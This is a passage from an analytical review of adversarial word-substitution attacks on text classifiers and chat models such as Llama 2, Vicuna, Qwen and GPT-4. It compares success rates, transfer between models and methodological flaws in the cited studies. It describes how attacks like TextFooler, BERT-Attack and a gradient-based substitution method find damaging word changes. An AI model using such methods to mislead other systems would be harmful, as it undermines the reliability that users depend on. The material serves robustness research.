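| MNLI, mismatched | TextFooler | 89.9% (1.8) | 72.1% (5.4) |
| MNLI, mismatched | BERT-Attack | 91.5% (1.0) | 83.3% (1.6) |

Both attacks did worse on the premise than on the hypothesis. Premises are about twice as long as hypotheses and contain more words that are irrelevant to the label. In the earlier example about the runner, the premise mentions that she is wearing purple, but the hypothesis is only about the finish line, so replacing "purple" should not help the attack.

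TextFooler also had to change a third of the words in the average SNLI premise, which must have made many premises hard to recognize. BERT-Attack needed to change fewer than two words. Its candidates fit the context better, but part of its advantage may come from removing antonyms only in sentiment tasks. In an entailment task, it could replace "asleep" with "awake", a one-word change that would alter the true label. Replacing "cat" with "dog" would often alter it too, though the words aren't antonyms. BERT-Attack's usual success with one word in the hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that BERT was making mistakes.

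### RTE, QNLI and two chat models

Abad Rocamora and colleagues mainly present Charmer, a character-level attack, but they also ran BAE, BERT-Attack and TextFooler for comparison. They tested the attacks on MNLI, RTE and QNLI. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and the attacks altered the sentence. The targets were fine-tuned classifiers and two open chat models from 2023, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Vicuna 7B. They asked the chat models to answer yes or no and read the probabilities of the two words, so the attacks had soft-label access.

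The study doesn't report the chat models' clean accuracy, but it can be calculated from the success rates. Each rate is a whole number of overturned answers divided by the number of answers that were right at first. Against Llama 2 on RTE, the three rates are 66.02%, 90.78% and 86.41%, which correspond to 136, 187 and 178 out of 206. The RTE test has 277 pairs, so Llama 2 apparently got 74% of them right. The clean accuracies below were all calculated this way, with 1,000 pairs for MNLI and QNLI, the most that the study used.

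| Target and task | Clean accuracy (calculated) | BAE | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 84% | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| BERT, QNLI | 90% | 40% | 70% | 81% |
| BERT, RTE | 73% | 65% | 68% | 80% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 88% | 67% | 98% | 90% |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92% | 42% | 71% | 76% |
| RoBERTa, RTE | 78% | 64% | 31% | 74% |
| Llama 2, QNLI | 72% | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama 2, RTE | 74% | 66% | 91% | 86% |
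| Vicuna, QNLI | 55% | 41% | 57% | 51% |
| Vicuna, RTE | 75% | 64% | 83% | 78% |

Against BERT and RoBERTa, all three attacks succeeded less often on QNLI than on MNLI. QNLI sentences are generally longer, and much of a sentence may be irrelevant to the question. Some of the successes on QNLI are doubtful. In one pair, the question asks what "came into force", and the sentence says that a new constitution did. TextFooler replaced "force" with a word related to its military sense, producing "went into troupes". The altered sentence arguably no longer answers the question.

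The BERT-Attack figures for BERT and RoBERTa call for more caution than the others because they don't match the number of correct answers implied by the other attacks' figures. They are consistent with tests on about 100 pairs (73 out of 79 for BERT on MNLI, for example). The 31% success rate for RoBERTa on RTE is probably too low to be due to chance. Against ALBERT, BERT-Attack succeeded on 98% of the MNLI pairs but only 10% of the RTE pairs, so something may have gone wrong with the RTE runs.

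Vicuna's results on QNLI say almost nothing about its robustness. There are only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 55% is barely better than guessing. By the formula in the previous section, about 83% of its right answers would be luck. On RTE, both chat models were about as accurate as BERT, and TextFooler overturned their answers about as often. (Two rows in the study's Vicuna table repeat rows from its Llama 2 table exactly, which is probably a copying error, but neither of those Vicuna results appears above.)

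These chat models are old, and more recent work doesn't fill the gap well. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran TextFooler on SciTail, an entailment dataset with two labels, but only against BERT and similar classifiers. They left out large generative models because Llama 3 8B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 had done worse than the classifiers on some of their unaltered test sets. CEAttack's tests on Llama 3 covered sentiment, news topics and yes/no questions, and the 2025 tests of Llama 3 on QNLI altered the instruction instead of the sentences. A current model would presumably have a much higher clean accuracy than Vicuna, but the 2024 figures can't show how well it would withstand word substitutions in entailment pairs.

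The SciTail results themselves are surprisingly low for TextFooler:

| Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8% | 44.5% | 52% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 42.8% | 54% |
| DeBERTa | 95.5% | 47.0% | 51% |

A possible reason is that breaking an entailment is easier than creating one, since almost any wrong word can make a supported claim unsupported but few can make an unsupported claim follow. If TextFooler overturned nearly all the entailed pairs and few of the others, its overall rate could be about 50%. This is a guess, because Wang and Lin don't report the two labels separately, and it doesn't explain why TextFooler reached 80% on RTE, which also has two labels.

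### Cues in the hypothesis

One explanation for the high success rates on SNLI and MNLI is that the models rely too little on the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled about 67% of SNLI pairs and 53% of MNLI pairs, compared with about a third for random guessing.

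Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses by reading a premise and writing one sentence for each label. For a contradiction, they often used a negative word such as "nobody". For an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". A model can therefore learn that "nobody" suggests contradiction and "instrument" suggests entailment without comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

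An attack could exploit this by removing a word the model associates with the right label or adding one it associates with a wrong label. TextFooler may have done so in another MNLI example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues. The premise is "The new rights are nice enough", and the hypothesis, "Everyone really likes the newest benefits", is neutral. TextFooler and BAE both replaced "Everyone" with "Nobody", and BERT no longer labeled the hypothesis neutral. The word "Nobody" alone may have caused the change, but a person might also say that the new hypothesis contradicts the premise, in which case the change was reasonable.

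The results for premises are evidence against relying too heavily on this explanation. A model that used only the hypothesis would never change its answer when an attacker altered the premise, but these attacks overturned 70% to 86% of BERT's correct answers. BERT must have been using the premise for most of those pairs, even if it also used cues in the hypothesis.

The hypothesis alone reveals more about the label in SNLI than in MNLI and, as expected, TextFooler's success rate against BERT was about six percentage points higher on SNLI. But MNLI hypotheses are also longer and more varied, so the difference could have other causes.

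A researcher could test for cues more directly by pairing the altered hypothesis with an unrelated premise. If the model still gave the same wrong answer in most cases, the wording of the hypothesis alone would probably be causing the error.

### Substitutions that change the true label

The other explanation is that the attacks often change the right answer. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 SNLI pairs that TextFooler had altered to attack BERT, mixed with unaltered pairs. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed 85% of the time, somewhat less often than for film reviews.

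If 15% of the successful attacks changed the true label, the corrected success rate on SNLI would be 95.5% × 85% = 81%. This correction could be too large, because people sometimes disagree about unaltered pairs. It could also be too small, because there were only two judges and a sample of 100 pairs has a margin of error of about seven points. The study still gives some reason to think that most of TextFooler's successes on SNLI were real errors. It doesn't show the same for BERT-Attack, which chooses candidate words differently.

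Label changes can also undermine training meant to make a model more robust. Jin and colleagues added altered SNLI pairs, with their original labels, to BERT's training data, which raised its accuracy under a new attack only from 4.0% to 8.3%. If some of the added pairs had "kid" in the premise and "girl" in the hypothesis but were still labeled as entailment, BERT would have learned that a running kid must be a girl.

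### One-word changes with known labels

Another study from 2018 helps separate these explanations. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg took premises from SNLI and made each hypothesis by replacing a single word in the premise. To give an invented example, "A man is holding a trumpet" might become "A man is holding a violin". People then checked the labels of the new pairs. Most were contradictions, because the new word was usually incompatible with the original.

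ESIM, one of the models that TextFooler attacked, correctly classified about 88% of the ordinary SNLI test pairs but only 66% of the new ones. People labeled the new pairs, so outdated labels can't explain these errors. The changes were also simple, and no search had selected the most damaging ones. ESIM therefore did have trouble telling how two words relate.

ESIM seems to have made these errors mainly because it lacked knowledge about words, rather than because it relied on cues in the hypothesis. A model that also received information about word relations from WordNet scored about 89% on SNLI and 84% on the new pairs. It learned from the same SNLI data, with the same cues, yet made half as many errors as ESIM on the new pairs. This explanation is plausible because ordinary word vectors place "trumpet" and "violin" close together and don't show that they are different instruments.

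However, these mistakes are the reverse of those a successful attack is supposed to reveal, in which a model changes its answer when it shouldn't. ESIM often kept treating the two sentences as equivalent when the new word had made them incompatible.

Scoring a label-changing substitution against the old label would give better models worse scores. If an attack replaces "trumpet" with "violin" and researchers don't update the label, a model that correctly changes its prediction counts as fooled, and one that keeps its old prediction counts as robust.

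The 66% also allows a rough estimate of how much such substitutions could inflate a success rate. If ESIM detects two out of three label changes, each label-changing candidate has about a two-thirds chance of producing a false success. With three such candidates, and assuming ESIM's predictions for them are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/3)³ = 96%. An attack could reach a success rate like TextFooler's without finding any real errors if enough of its candidates change the label.

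The human labels suggest that TextFooler didn't get most of its successes on SNLI this way. For the other attacks, the best check would be to have people label the altered pairs and score the model against those labels. A model that answered "contradiction" for the violin example would then be marked correct.

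## How results differ between target models

On SNLI, TextFooler turned 94% to 96% of correct answers into wrong ones for InferSent, ESIM and BERT, three quite different models. When nearly every attack succeeds, success rates can differ only slightly, even if some models are more robust than others. Differences in robustness are clearer when the attacker gets fewer tries.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested four word-substitution attacks, each limited to 100 queries per text, on three fine-tuned classifiers: BERT (2018), an LSTM (a 1997 design) and TextCNN, a convolutional network (2014). On each of the four datasets they used, every attack succeeded least often against BERT. On AG News, for example, TextFooler overturned 19% of BERT's correct answers, 23% of TextCNN's and 29% of the LSTM's. All three classifiers were between 90% and 93% accurate on the unaltered AG News texts, so lucky guesses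 among their correct answers don't explain the gap.

BERT therefore seems more robust than the older networks, but it differs from them in size, design and training. Finding out which of these differences matter requires varying them one at a time.

### Size

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked three model families in several sizes, after fine-tuning every model on each task. T5 (Google, 2019) is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input and another writes the answer. OPT (Meta, 2022) and the first Llama (Meta, 2023) are decoder-only models, which read a text from left to right and continue it.

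The attack needs the model's weights. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's error for each word's vector, and pick a word with a strong influence on the error.
2. Find possible replacements with DeepFool, an algorithm from research on image classifiers, and drop any that are too dissimilar to the original word.
3. For each remaining candidate, compute how the text's vector would change (r) and multiply that change by the gradient (v). Choose the candidate with the largest r · v.
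4. Repeat with the new text.

Suppose v is (3, 1), and two candidates change the text's vector by (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their dot products with v are 3 and 2, so the attack chooses the first. The second moves the text further, but in a direction that affects the error less.

The tasks were sentiment (IMDB and SST-2), news topics (AG News), paraphrases (MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same) and DBpedia, which has 14 categories such as companies, athletes and villages. These were the success rates:

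| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million parameters | 85% | 73% | 96% | 58% | 60% |
| T5, 220 million | 95% | 86% | 92% | 41% | 58% |
| T5, 770 million | 83% | 94% | 78% | 29% | 25% |
| T5, 3 billion | 64% | 84% | 87% | 21% | 13% |
| T5, 11 billion | 48% | 77% | 92% | 8% | 11% |
| OPT, 125 million | 23% | 16% | 22% | 26% | 28% |
| OPT, 350 million | 19% | 14% | 25% | 27% | 29% |
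| OPT, 1.3 billion | 19% | 13% | 15% | 28% | 28% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 17% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 24% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 16% | 10% | 13% | 24% | 21% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 15% | 19% | 12% | 18% | 20% |
| Llama, 7 billion | 14% | 15% | 11% | 22% | 23% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 13% | 16% | 12% | 18% | 27% |

(Two figures for the largest T5 are corrections. The paper's main table has 66% on IMDB, but that row is identical to one for a different model, Flan-T5, in a later table, which lists T5 at 48%. For AG News the main table has 15%, which is simply 100% minus the accuracy under attack. The usual formula gives 8%.)

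Larger T5 models were much more robust on the two topic tasks, where the attack success rate fell from about 60% to about 10%, but they weren't clearly more robust on SST-2 or MRPC. OPT improved more evenly across tasks but much less. A hundredfold increase in size lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 10 points on four tasks. On SST-2, the rate fell until OPT reached 6.7 billion parameters and then nearly doubled. The two Llama models were about equally robust.

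Yang and colleagues suggest that the exceptions may occur because a larger model's gradients identify the influential words more precisely. If so, the attack gets stronger as the model grows, and the success rate reflects both the larger model's greater robustness and the stronger attack. Any gradient attack has this drawback as a measure of robustness, because its strength can differ between models even though it follows the same steps on each.

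### Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

Attacks succeeded far less often against OPT and Llama than against T5 on IMDB, SST-2 and MRPC. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models are more robust to synonym substitution, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

The pattern reverses on the topic tasks once the models are large. On DBpedia, the attack succeeded 11% of the time against the largest T5, 20% against the largest OPT and 27% against the larger Llama. This suggests that the decoder-only structure of OPT and Llama does not in itself make a model robust, since it should then help on topic tasks too.

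The attack also changed far more words for T5. On IMDB, it replaced 14% of the words for the 3-billion-parameter T5 and only 4% for the OPT of similar size. Yang and colleagues define the replacement rate as how much the input has to change before the prediction does, so a high rate should be a sign of strength, but they treat it as another sign of weakness in T5. The rates may also differ because the attack found fewer usable replacements for OPT and stopped early. Even the smallest OPT lost only 16% of its correct answers on SST-2, which is surprisingly good for a model about the size of BERT.

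GPT-2 (2019), another decoder-only model, did much worse in a different study. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) reports TextFooler attacks on AG News against GPT-2 and RoBERTa (2019), both with an added classification layer. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 27.6%, an attack success rate of 71%. RoBERTa, which reads in both directions like BERT, fell from 94.5% to 42.9%, a success rate of 55%. The two models had different training data, so this doesn't show that decoder-only models are weaker either, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are generally stronger.

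### How the model learned the task

Yang and colleagues' comparisons of training methods are more informative, because each changes only one thing about the same model. Two memory-saving methods made almost no difference to the attack success rate on IMDB. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, changed it by less than half a percentage point for each of three models. Storing the weights with 16, 8 or 4 bits of precision changed it by two points at most.

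Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, seems to have made T5 easier to attack. Flan-T5 (2022) is the instruction-tuned version. On IMDB, the attack succeeded more often against Flan-T5 than against plain T5 at four of the five sizes:

| Size | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 85% | 90% |
| 220 million | 95% | 89% |
| 770 million | 83% | 87% |
| 3 billion | 64% | 75% |
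| 11 billion | 48% | 66% |

Yang and colleagues think that Flan-T5 had already been trained on data similar to IMDB, so its gradients more accurately identified the words that mattered. If so, the results again reflect a stronger attack rather than a weaker model, and an attacker without the weights might find no difference. The figures are also far from the 0% that Gidatkar and colleagues reported for Flan-T5 on a handful of texts.

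A model can classify text through an added layer that outputs one score per label, or by answering with a word such as "positive". On IMDB, using the added layer instead of a word answer raised the attack success rate from 23% to 32% for the smallest OPT model and from 19% to 27% for the next smallest. For the four larger models, the two methods never differed by more than about 1.5 points, and at 1.3 billion parameters attacks succeeded slightly less often with the added layer.

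Raman and colleagues had already studied this choice in smaller models. They attached a short template to each text, such as "This is a ___ statement", and trained the whole model to fill the blank with the right label. For each label, they averaged the scores from four such templates. Unlike a prompted chatbot, the model still learns from thousands of labeled examples. They compared this method with the usual added layer on RoBERTa and attacked both versions with TextFooler. The attack could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on the other datasets, including BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

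| Dataset | Accuracy, added layer | Success rate | Accuracy, templates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.6% → 40.2% | 57% | 93.9% → 46.9% | 50% |
| AG News | 94.5% → 42.9% | 55% | 94.3% → 51.5% | 45% |
| BoolQ | 80.6% → 28.2% | 65% | 82.0% → 42.9% | 48% |
| DBpedia | 97.3% → 43.8% | 55% | 97.0% → 57.2% | 41% |
| MRPC | 87.9% → 41.5% | 53% | 88.4% → 44.8% | 49% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, so the templates' advantage isn't a side effect of a better classifier. Part of the advantage comes from averaging over four templates, because an attacker has to find a replacement that misleads the model under most of them. With only one template, accuracy under attack on BoolQ was 35.9%, about halfway between the results for the added layer and the full method.

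Raman and colleagues propose two explanations for the rest. The first is that the added layer starts with random weights, and training it distorts what the model learned earlier. They tested this by removing most of the random weights, which raised accuracy under attack on BoolQ from 28.2% to 37.4%. Fitting the new layer before training the rest of the model raised it to 37.5%. Both are slightly higher than the accuracy with a single template, so on this dataset the random weights could explain the template's whole advantage over an added layer.

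The other explanation, from Raman and colleagues, is that filling in a blank resembles RoBERTa's original training. When they started from a RoBERTa without that training, the advantage disappeared, and the template version did slightly worse than the added layer (11.7% and 14.8% on BoolQ). This result fits both explanations equally well, because an untrained model has learned nothing that random weights could distort.

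The model did about as well when its answer labels were "jack" and "john" instead of "true" and "false".

The raw figures also overstate how often the attack exposed real errors. Raman and colleagues showed graduate students BoolQ questions that had fooled a version of the model given extra training to resist attacks. The students answered 85% of the original questions correctly but only 74% of the altered ones, so some alterations must have changed or obscured the answer.

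### The same model with and without training on the task

*PivotAttack*, from March 2026, allows a direct test of what a prompted model loses by having no training on the task, because the researchers attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024), a small model from Alibaba, both as a prompted model and after fine-tuning. Their attack sees only labels. It looks for a small set of "pivot" words that keep the answer stable as long as they stay in place, then replaces those words. With 100 queries per text, *PivotAttack* reports these success rates:

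| Target | Yelp | Amazon | MR | SST-2 | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018), fine-tuned | 9.7% | 15.5% | 47.5% | 30.6% | 39.7% |
| DistilBERT (2019), fine-tuned | 8.6% | 11.7% | 33.5% | 32.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (2024), fine-tuned | 3.9% | 6.5% | 32.1% | 29.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (2024), prompted | 16.1% | 21.8% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 3 (2025), prompted | 39.8% | 34.9% | 62.2% | 54.6% | 88.7% |

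Fine-tuning lowered Qwen's success rate on every dataset, as it did for each of the seven other attacks, so all 40 comparisons had the same outcome. The effect is much larger than that of templates in Raman and colleagues' tests, which suggests that training on the task matters more than the form of the output.

The 93.5% success rate on Yahoo is odd because the attack changed only about 1% of the words. Yahoo's topics overlap, and a question about a wedding might belong under either "Society & Culture" or "Family & Relationships". Unlike a fine-tuned model, a prompted one hasn't been trained on how the dataset separates these topics, so a tiny change in wording may be enough to change its answer. If so, the high rate mostly reflects unclear labels and doesn't show that Qwen can't understand the questions.

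Gemma 3, the newest model in the table, was easier to attack than BERT on all five datasets. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was at least as robust as BERT on four of them.

### Successive releases

A newer version of a model may be better at most tasks but no harder to fool. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of Llama (2023 to 2024) and four of Qwen (2024 to 2025). They altered the instructions, the inputs or both on sentiment analysis, duplicate-question detection and three entailment tasks.

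The tests used existing adversarial texts and did not search for new ones against each model. The altered instructions came from the collection behind *PromptRobust*, and the altered inputs came from AdvGLUE, a 2021 set made to fool much smaller models. Both sets mix word substitutions with other changes. The results therefore show whether old adversarial texts still work on new models, which can withstand them more easily than texts found by a new search against each model.

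Even so, newer versions often did worse. The most extreme case was the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. On SST-2 without examples in the prompt, its accuracy with unaltered instructions was 18.9%, compared with 87.4% for the June 2023 version and 74.2% for the January 2024 version. Altered instructions reduced the November, June and January versions to 3.8%, 55.6% and 43.0% respectively. Liu, Cong and colleagues read the November version's replies and found that it often ignored the required answer format. Misjudging the reviews could not alone explain its 18.9% accuracy, because guessing between the two labels would give about 50%.

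GPT-4 shows a different problem with reading these results. On MNLI, with three examples in the prompt, its versions scored as follows:

| GPT-4 version | Ordinary instruction | Altered instruction | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.1% | 87.7% | −1% |
| November 2023 | 83.7% | 82.7% | 1% |
| January 2024 | 85.9% | 85.0% | 1% |
| April 2024 | 68.5% | 65.2% | 5% |

The April 2024 version has by far the lowest accuracy with an altered instruction, mostly because it does worse at the task in this setup even with the original instruction. Its sensitivity to the wording increased only slightly. Accuracy fell less across the three GPT-4o versions, all from 2024. With altered instructions on QNLI, it was 88.9%, 88.1% and 83.0%, from oldest to newest.

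Label formats also affected the open models. Llama splits "not entailment" into five tokens, and the newest 70-billion-parameter version, Llama 3, scored worst on QNLI mainly because its answers didn't match the labels. Among the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the latest release (2025) lost a larger share of its performance than its predecessors in 11 of 15 comparisons. That may be a real decline, but the altered inputs were weak. Across the three Qwen size groups, they lowered accuracy in only 29 of 50 cases.

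Liu, Cong and colleagues suspect that safety training is partly responsible, because the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was also the best of the three at refusing jailbreaks. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model (2024) on about 20,000 safety examples. The trained model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on SST-2, QNLI and duplicate questions. The experiment shows that safety training can cause such a trade-off, but doesn't establish that it did so in OpenAI's models.

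In weekly tests, accuracy on three of the five tasks fell within a week after OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one in February 2024. The drop affected any developer who used that name. A robustness test is valid only for the version tested, so developers should use a fixed version or repeat the test after each change.

### Robustness and access

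A model is robust if its answers survive small changes to the text. An attack's success rate depends both on the model's robustness and on whether the attacker can find the changes that would work, so models behind limited interfaces look more robust than they are.

Against BERT on MR, for example, TextFooler's success rate was only about half as high with a limit of 100 queries as without one.

Attackers usually have limited access to large models. CEAttack, which did not use the model's output probabilities, overturned about 20% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers on SST-2. BERT-Attack, which did use them, overturned 84% of the correct answers of a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned for sentiment. The newer model alone can't explain a gap this large. PromptAttack also had limited access to GPT-4o, so its failure there is weak evidence that the model is robust.

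Comparing target models across studies is risky even when attackers have the same access to the model. With 100 queries, LeapAttack succeeded against BERT on MR 27% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' tests, 38% in *PivotAttack* and 63% in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' tests. These differences are larger than most of the differences between models in this section.

SEP-Attack offers a fairer comparison within one study, because it sends every target at most ten finished texts and needs only the labels. The years in brackets are those of the model or, for the LSTM and TextCNN, the design:

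| Target | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, success | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 89.9% | 63.2% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| TextCNN (2014) | 90.3% | 63.7% | 92.5% | 82.9% |
| BERT (2018) | 93.0% | 58.8% | 97.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 82.4% | 32.3% | 95.0% | 64.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023) | 75.0% | 41.6% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) | 81.6% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 65.0% |

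With equal access, the prompted models still lost fewer of their correct answers than the classifiers did, so limited access doesn't fully explain the lower success rates against them. But the attack built its texts on small classifiers, which may resemble BERT more than they resemble Llama. An older method that also builds its texts this way showed no such gap on AG News, with success rates of 13% against BERT and 10% to 17% against the three prompted models. And when Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on HotFlip's adversarial texts, SEP-Attack's success rate against it on AG News fell to 33%, about the same as against GPT-3.5.

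Results for a prompted model also always depend partly on the prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's clean accuracy on AG News was 82% here but about 62% in Formento and colleagues' tests. The samples differed, but the 20-point gap probably comes mostly from the prompt and from how the researchers turned replies into labels.

*PivotAttack* also gave the attacker the same access to every target, and the prompted models it tested were mostly easier to fool than BERT. It is therefore still unclear whether prompted models are more robust than fine-tuned classifiers, and the answer seems to depend on the model, the task and the attack.

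The targets are also old compared with the attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, from June 2026, tests a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. In one test, a genetic algorithm reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 77% to 6%, a result that adds little to what researchers knew in 2018. The newest model that any of these studies attacked by searching for damaging word substitutions is Gemma 3, from 2025. The trends above are too inconsistent to predict what such a search would find against a model released in 2026.

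## Whether an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who can't query the target model often enough can attack a different one, the source model, and hope the resulting text fools both. SEP-Attack, described earlier, works this way. The transfer rate is the attack success rate of texts made against the source on the target.

Suppose an attack changes a source model's answer on 900 film reviews. The target model labels 855 of the original reviews correctly but gets 128 of those wrong after the changes, so the transfer rate is 128/855 = 15%. Some researchers instead count every altered review that the target gets wrong, including the 45 it mislabeled before the changes. If it still gets all 45 wrong, the rate becomes 173/900 = 19%, although the attack did no more damage. The gap between the two figures grows when the target is bad at the task even without an attack.

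### Reading a transfer table

Li, Chen and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on five models to make adversarial IMDB reviews, then tested each set of reviews on the other models and on ChatGPT. In the table below, each row shows the model used to make the reviews, and each column shows the model they were tested on. Baichuan is a large Chinese language model.

| Made against | CNN | LSTM | BERT | LLaMA | Baichuan | ChatGPT |
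|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 94.7% | 17.3% | 12.6% | 12.1% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LSTM | 22.9% | 94.1% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 24.0% | 14.4% |
| BERT | 19.8% | 19.4% | 91.0% | 8.7% | 19.6% | 12.6% |
| LLaMA | 21.7% | 22.0% | 16.6% | 86.1% | 27.2% | 16.2% |
| Baichuan | 21.2% | 22.1% | 18.3% | 16.0% | 89.3% | 14.8% |

Attacks succeeded 86% to 95% of the time on the model they were made against. The same altered reviews succeeded only 9% to 27% of the time on other models, and 11% to 16% of the time on ChatGPT.

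Each row of the table covers reviews made against one source model, and each column covers one target. Excluding direct attacks, the average success rate ranges from 11.6% (LLaMA) to 23.2% (Baichuan) by target, but only from 15.0% (the CNN) to 20.7% (LLaMA) by source, so the choice of target mattered more. These averages are calculated from the table's cells, and three of the five averages printed in the paper don't match them. LLaMA and Baichuan, the two large open models, were the hardest and easiest targets respectively, which suggests that size alone doesn't protect a model. Transfer can also differ by direction. Reviews made against BERT fooled LLaMA 8.7% of the time, while reviews made against LLaMA fooled BERT 16.6% of the time.

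Even the low rates may overstate how much the models have in common, because the experiment has no control with random replacements. Invalid texts can also raise the transfer rate. If a substitution actually turns a positive review negative, every competent model should change its answer, so a high transfer rate can be a sign of bad adversarial examples.

### Do the models rank words differently?

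Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in importance scores, which BERT-Attack uses to decide which words to replace first. In one sentence they plotted, a few words scored much higher than the rest under BERT, while the scores under LLaMA were almost equal. A CNN and an LSTM also produced different scores for a sentence. If two models rely on different words, an attack on one may not replace the words the other relies on.

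This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The plots show single sentences, though Li, Chen and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They don't check whether pairs of models with similar rankings have higher transfer rates, which would at least show whether the two are correlated.

Their table also doesn't fit the explanation well. If LLaMA's scores are nearly equal, its ranking is close to arbitrary, so reviews made against it should transfer poorly to other models. Yet those reviews had the highest average transfer rate. Perhaps the attack had to change more words to fool LLaMA. Their TF-Attack changed 13.1% of the words when attacking LLaMA and 9.1% when attacking the CNN, and BERT-Attack may well have done the same.

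A second explanation is that BERT-Attack chooses replacements that lower the source's confidence and stops as soon as the source's answer changes. Suppose that replacing "superb" with "sterling" lowers the source's probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.48, but another model's only from 0.95 to 0.70. Even if "superb" is the most important word for both models, the altered review would fool only the first. TF-Attack, by Li, Chen and colleagues, adds random noise to the source's confidence so that the search doesn't fit one model too closely.

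TF-Attack's reviews transferred much better than BERT-Attack's, with gains of 15 to 59 percentage points on other models. Adding the gains to the earlier rates gives 26% to 39% on ChatGPT. (These sums are approximate. The same addition gives 98.5% for a direct attack on LLaMA, while other results in the paper put it at 91.8% or 87.7%.)

TF-Attack's gains could come from taking its ranking from ChatGPT or from the noise, misspellings and user names it adds, so it is unclear whether ranking was the problem. Li, Chen and colleagues swapped the ranking on its own, but they report only how that affected success against LLaMA itself, not transfer.

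The average gain on ChatGPT was 19 points, the smallest of the six targets. This is surprising if ranking is the main cause of the gains, because ChatGPT's ranking should then help most against ChatGPT itself. The result isn't decisive, since the words ChatGPT ranks as important may not be the ones that drive its answers. A cleaner test would run BERT-Attack twice on the same source, once with the source's ranking and once with the target's, and compare the transfer rates.

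### Architecture and tokenization

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made a much larger comparison in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They tested 63 classifiers, all trained on the same data for each task. They varied the architecture, the source of the word vectors, the number of layers and the tokenization (whole words, pieces of words or single characters), one at a time. They attacked 1,000 texts from MR and 1,000 from AG News with PWWS and the genetic attack, and took 500 successful texts from each source. Both attacks could use only WordNet synonyms with the same part of speech.

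Some models are easy to fool whichever model the attack was made against, so Yuan and colleagues first measured a base rate for each target. They trained the same model twice from different random starting weights, attacked one copy, and tested the resulting texts on the other. In their example, model A has a base rate of 90% and model B has a base rate of 60%. Texts made against model C fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. Relative to the base rates, these texts transfer better to B, because they fall 10 points short of B's rate and 20 points short of A's.

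The next table shows the average shortfall, in percentage points, when the source and target differed in one feature:

| Feature that differs | PWWS, AG News | Genetic, AG News | PWWS, MR | Genetic, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

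Tokenization mattered most in every column. One possible reason is that a model that reads whole words may have learned nothing about a rare replacement such as "splendiferous", while a model that reads pieces or characters can still use its resemblance to "splendid". A substitution that works because the source model hasn't learned the new word would then fail on a model that reads pieces or characters. These effects depend heavily on the attack, though. Texts from the genetic attack transferred to a different model almost as well as to a retrained copy.

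For PWWS on AG News, the transfer rates between architectures were as follows. The BERT family here means BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Made against | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

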